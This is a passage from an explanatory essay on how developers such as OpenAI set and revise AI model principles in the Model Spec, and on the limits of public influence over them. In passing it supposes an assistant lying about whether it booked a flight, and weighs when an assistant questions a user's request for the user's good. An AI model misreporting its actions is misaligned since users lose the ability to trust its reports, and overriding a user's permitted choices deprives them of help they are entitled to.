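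But the developer chooses those principles. In the October revision, OpenAI removed the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious" as part of retiring its detailed style guidance, although Mowshowitz argues that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. It also made the rule on controlling side effects one that users can override, which they couldn't before. OpenAI didn't need its users' agreement to make these changes, which affect everyone who uses the models.

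OpenAI tries to involve the public. It has placed its *Model Spec* (2025) in the public domain and invites discussion of how to improve it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's aim as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". In 2025 OpenAI compared the public's rankings of answers with those of a model that applied the Spec, and found that they mostly agreed. However, it called the Spec "inherently underspecified" and said that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read the rules. If so, a model that interprets written principles can reintroduce a bias that those principles should correct.

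Even without a written document, developers would have this power, because they choose the raters, instructions and reward signals, mostly out of public view. Writing the principles down makes those choices easier to criticise, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company the authority to change them.

Few people would want an assistant to lie about whether it had booked a flight, so a fixed rule against such lies will rarely frustrate users, and it protects them from a failure that their ratings might miss. People disagree much more about when an assistant should, for the user's own good, question a request. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Alice's request for unhealthy food would be a difficult case, because she had earlier asked her assistant to refuse such requests.
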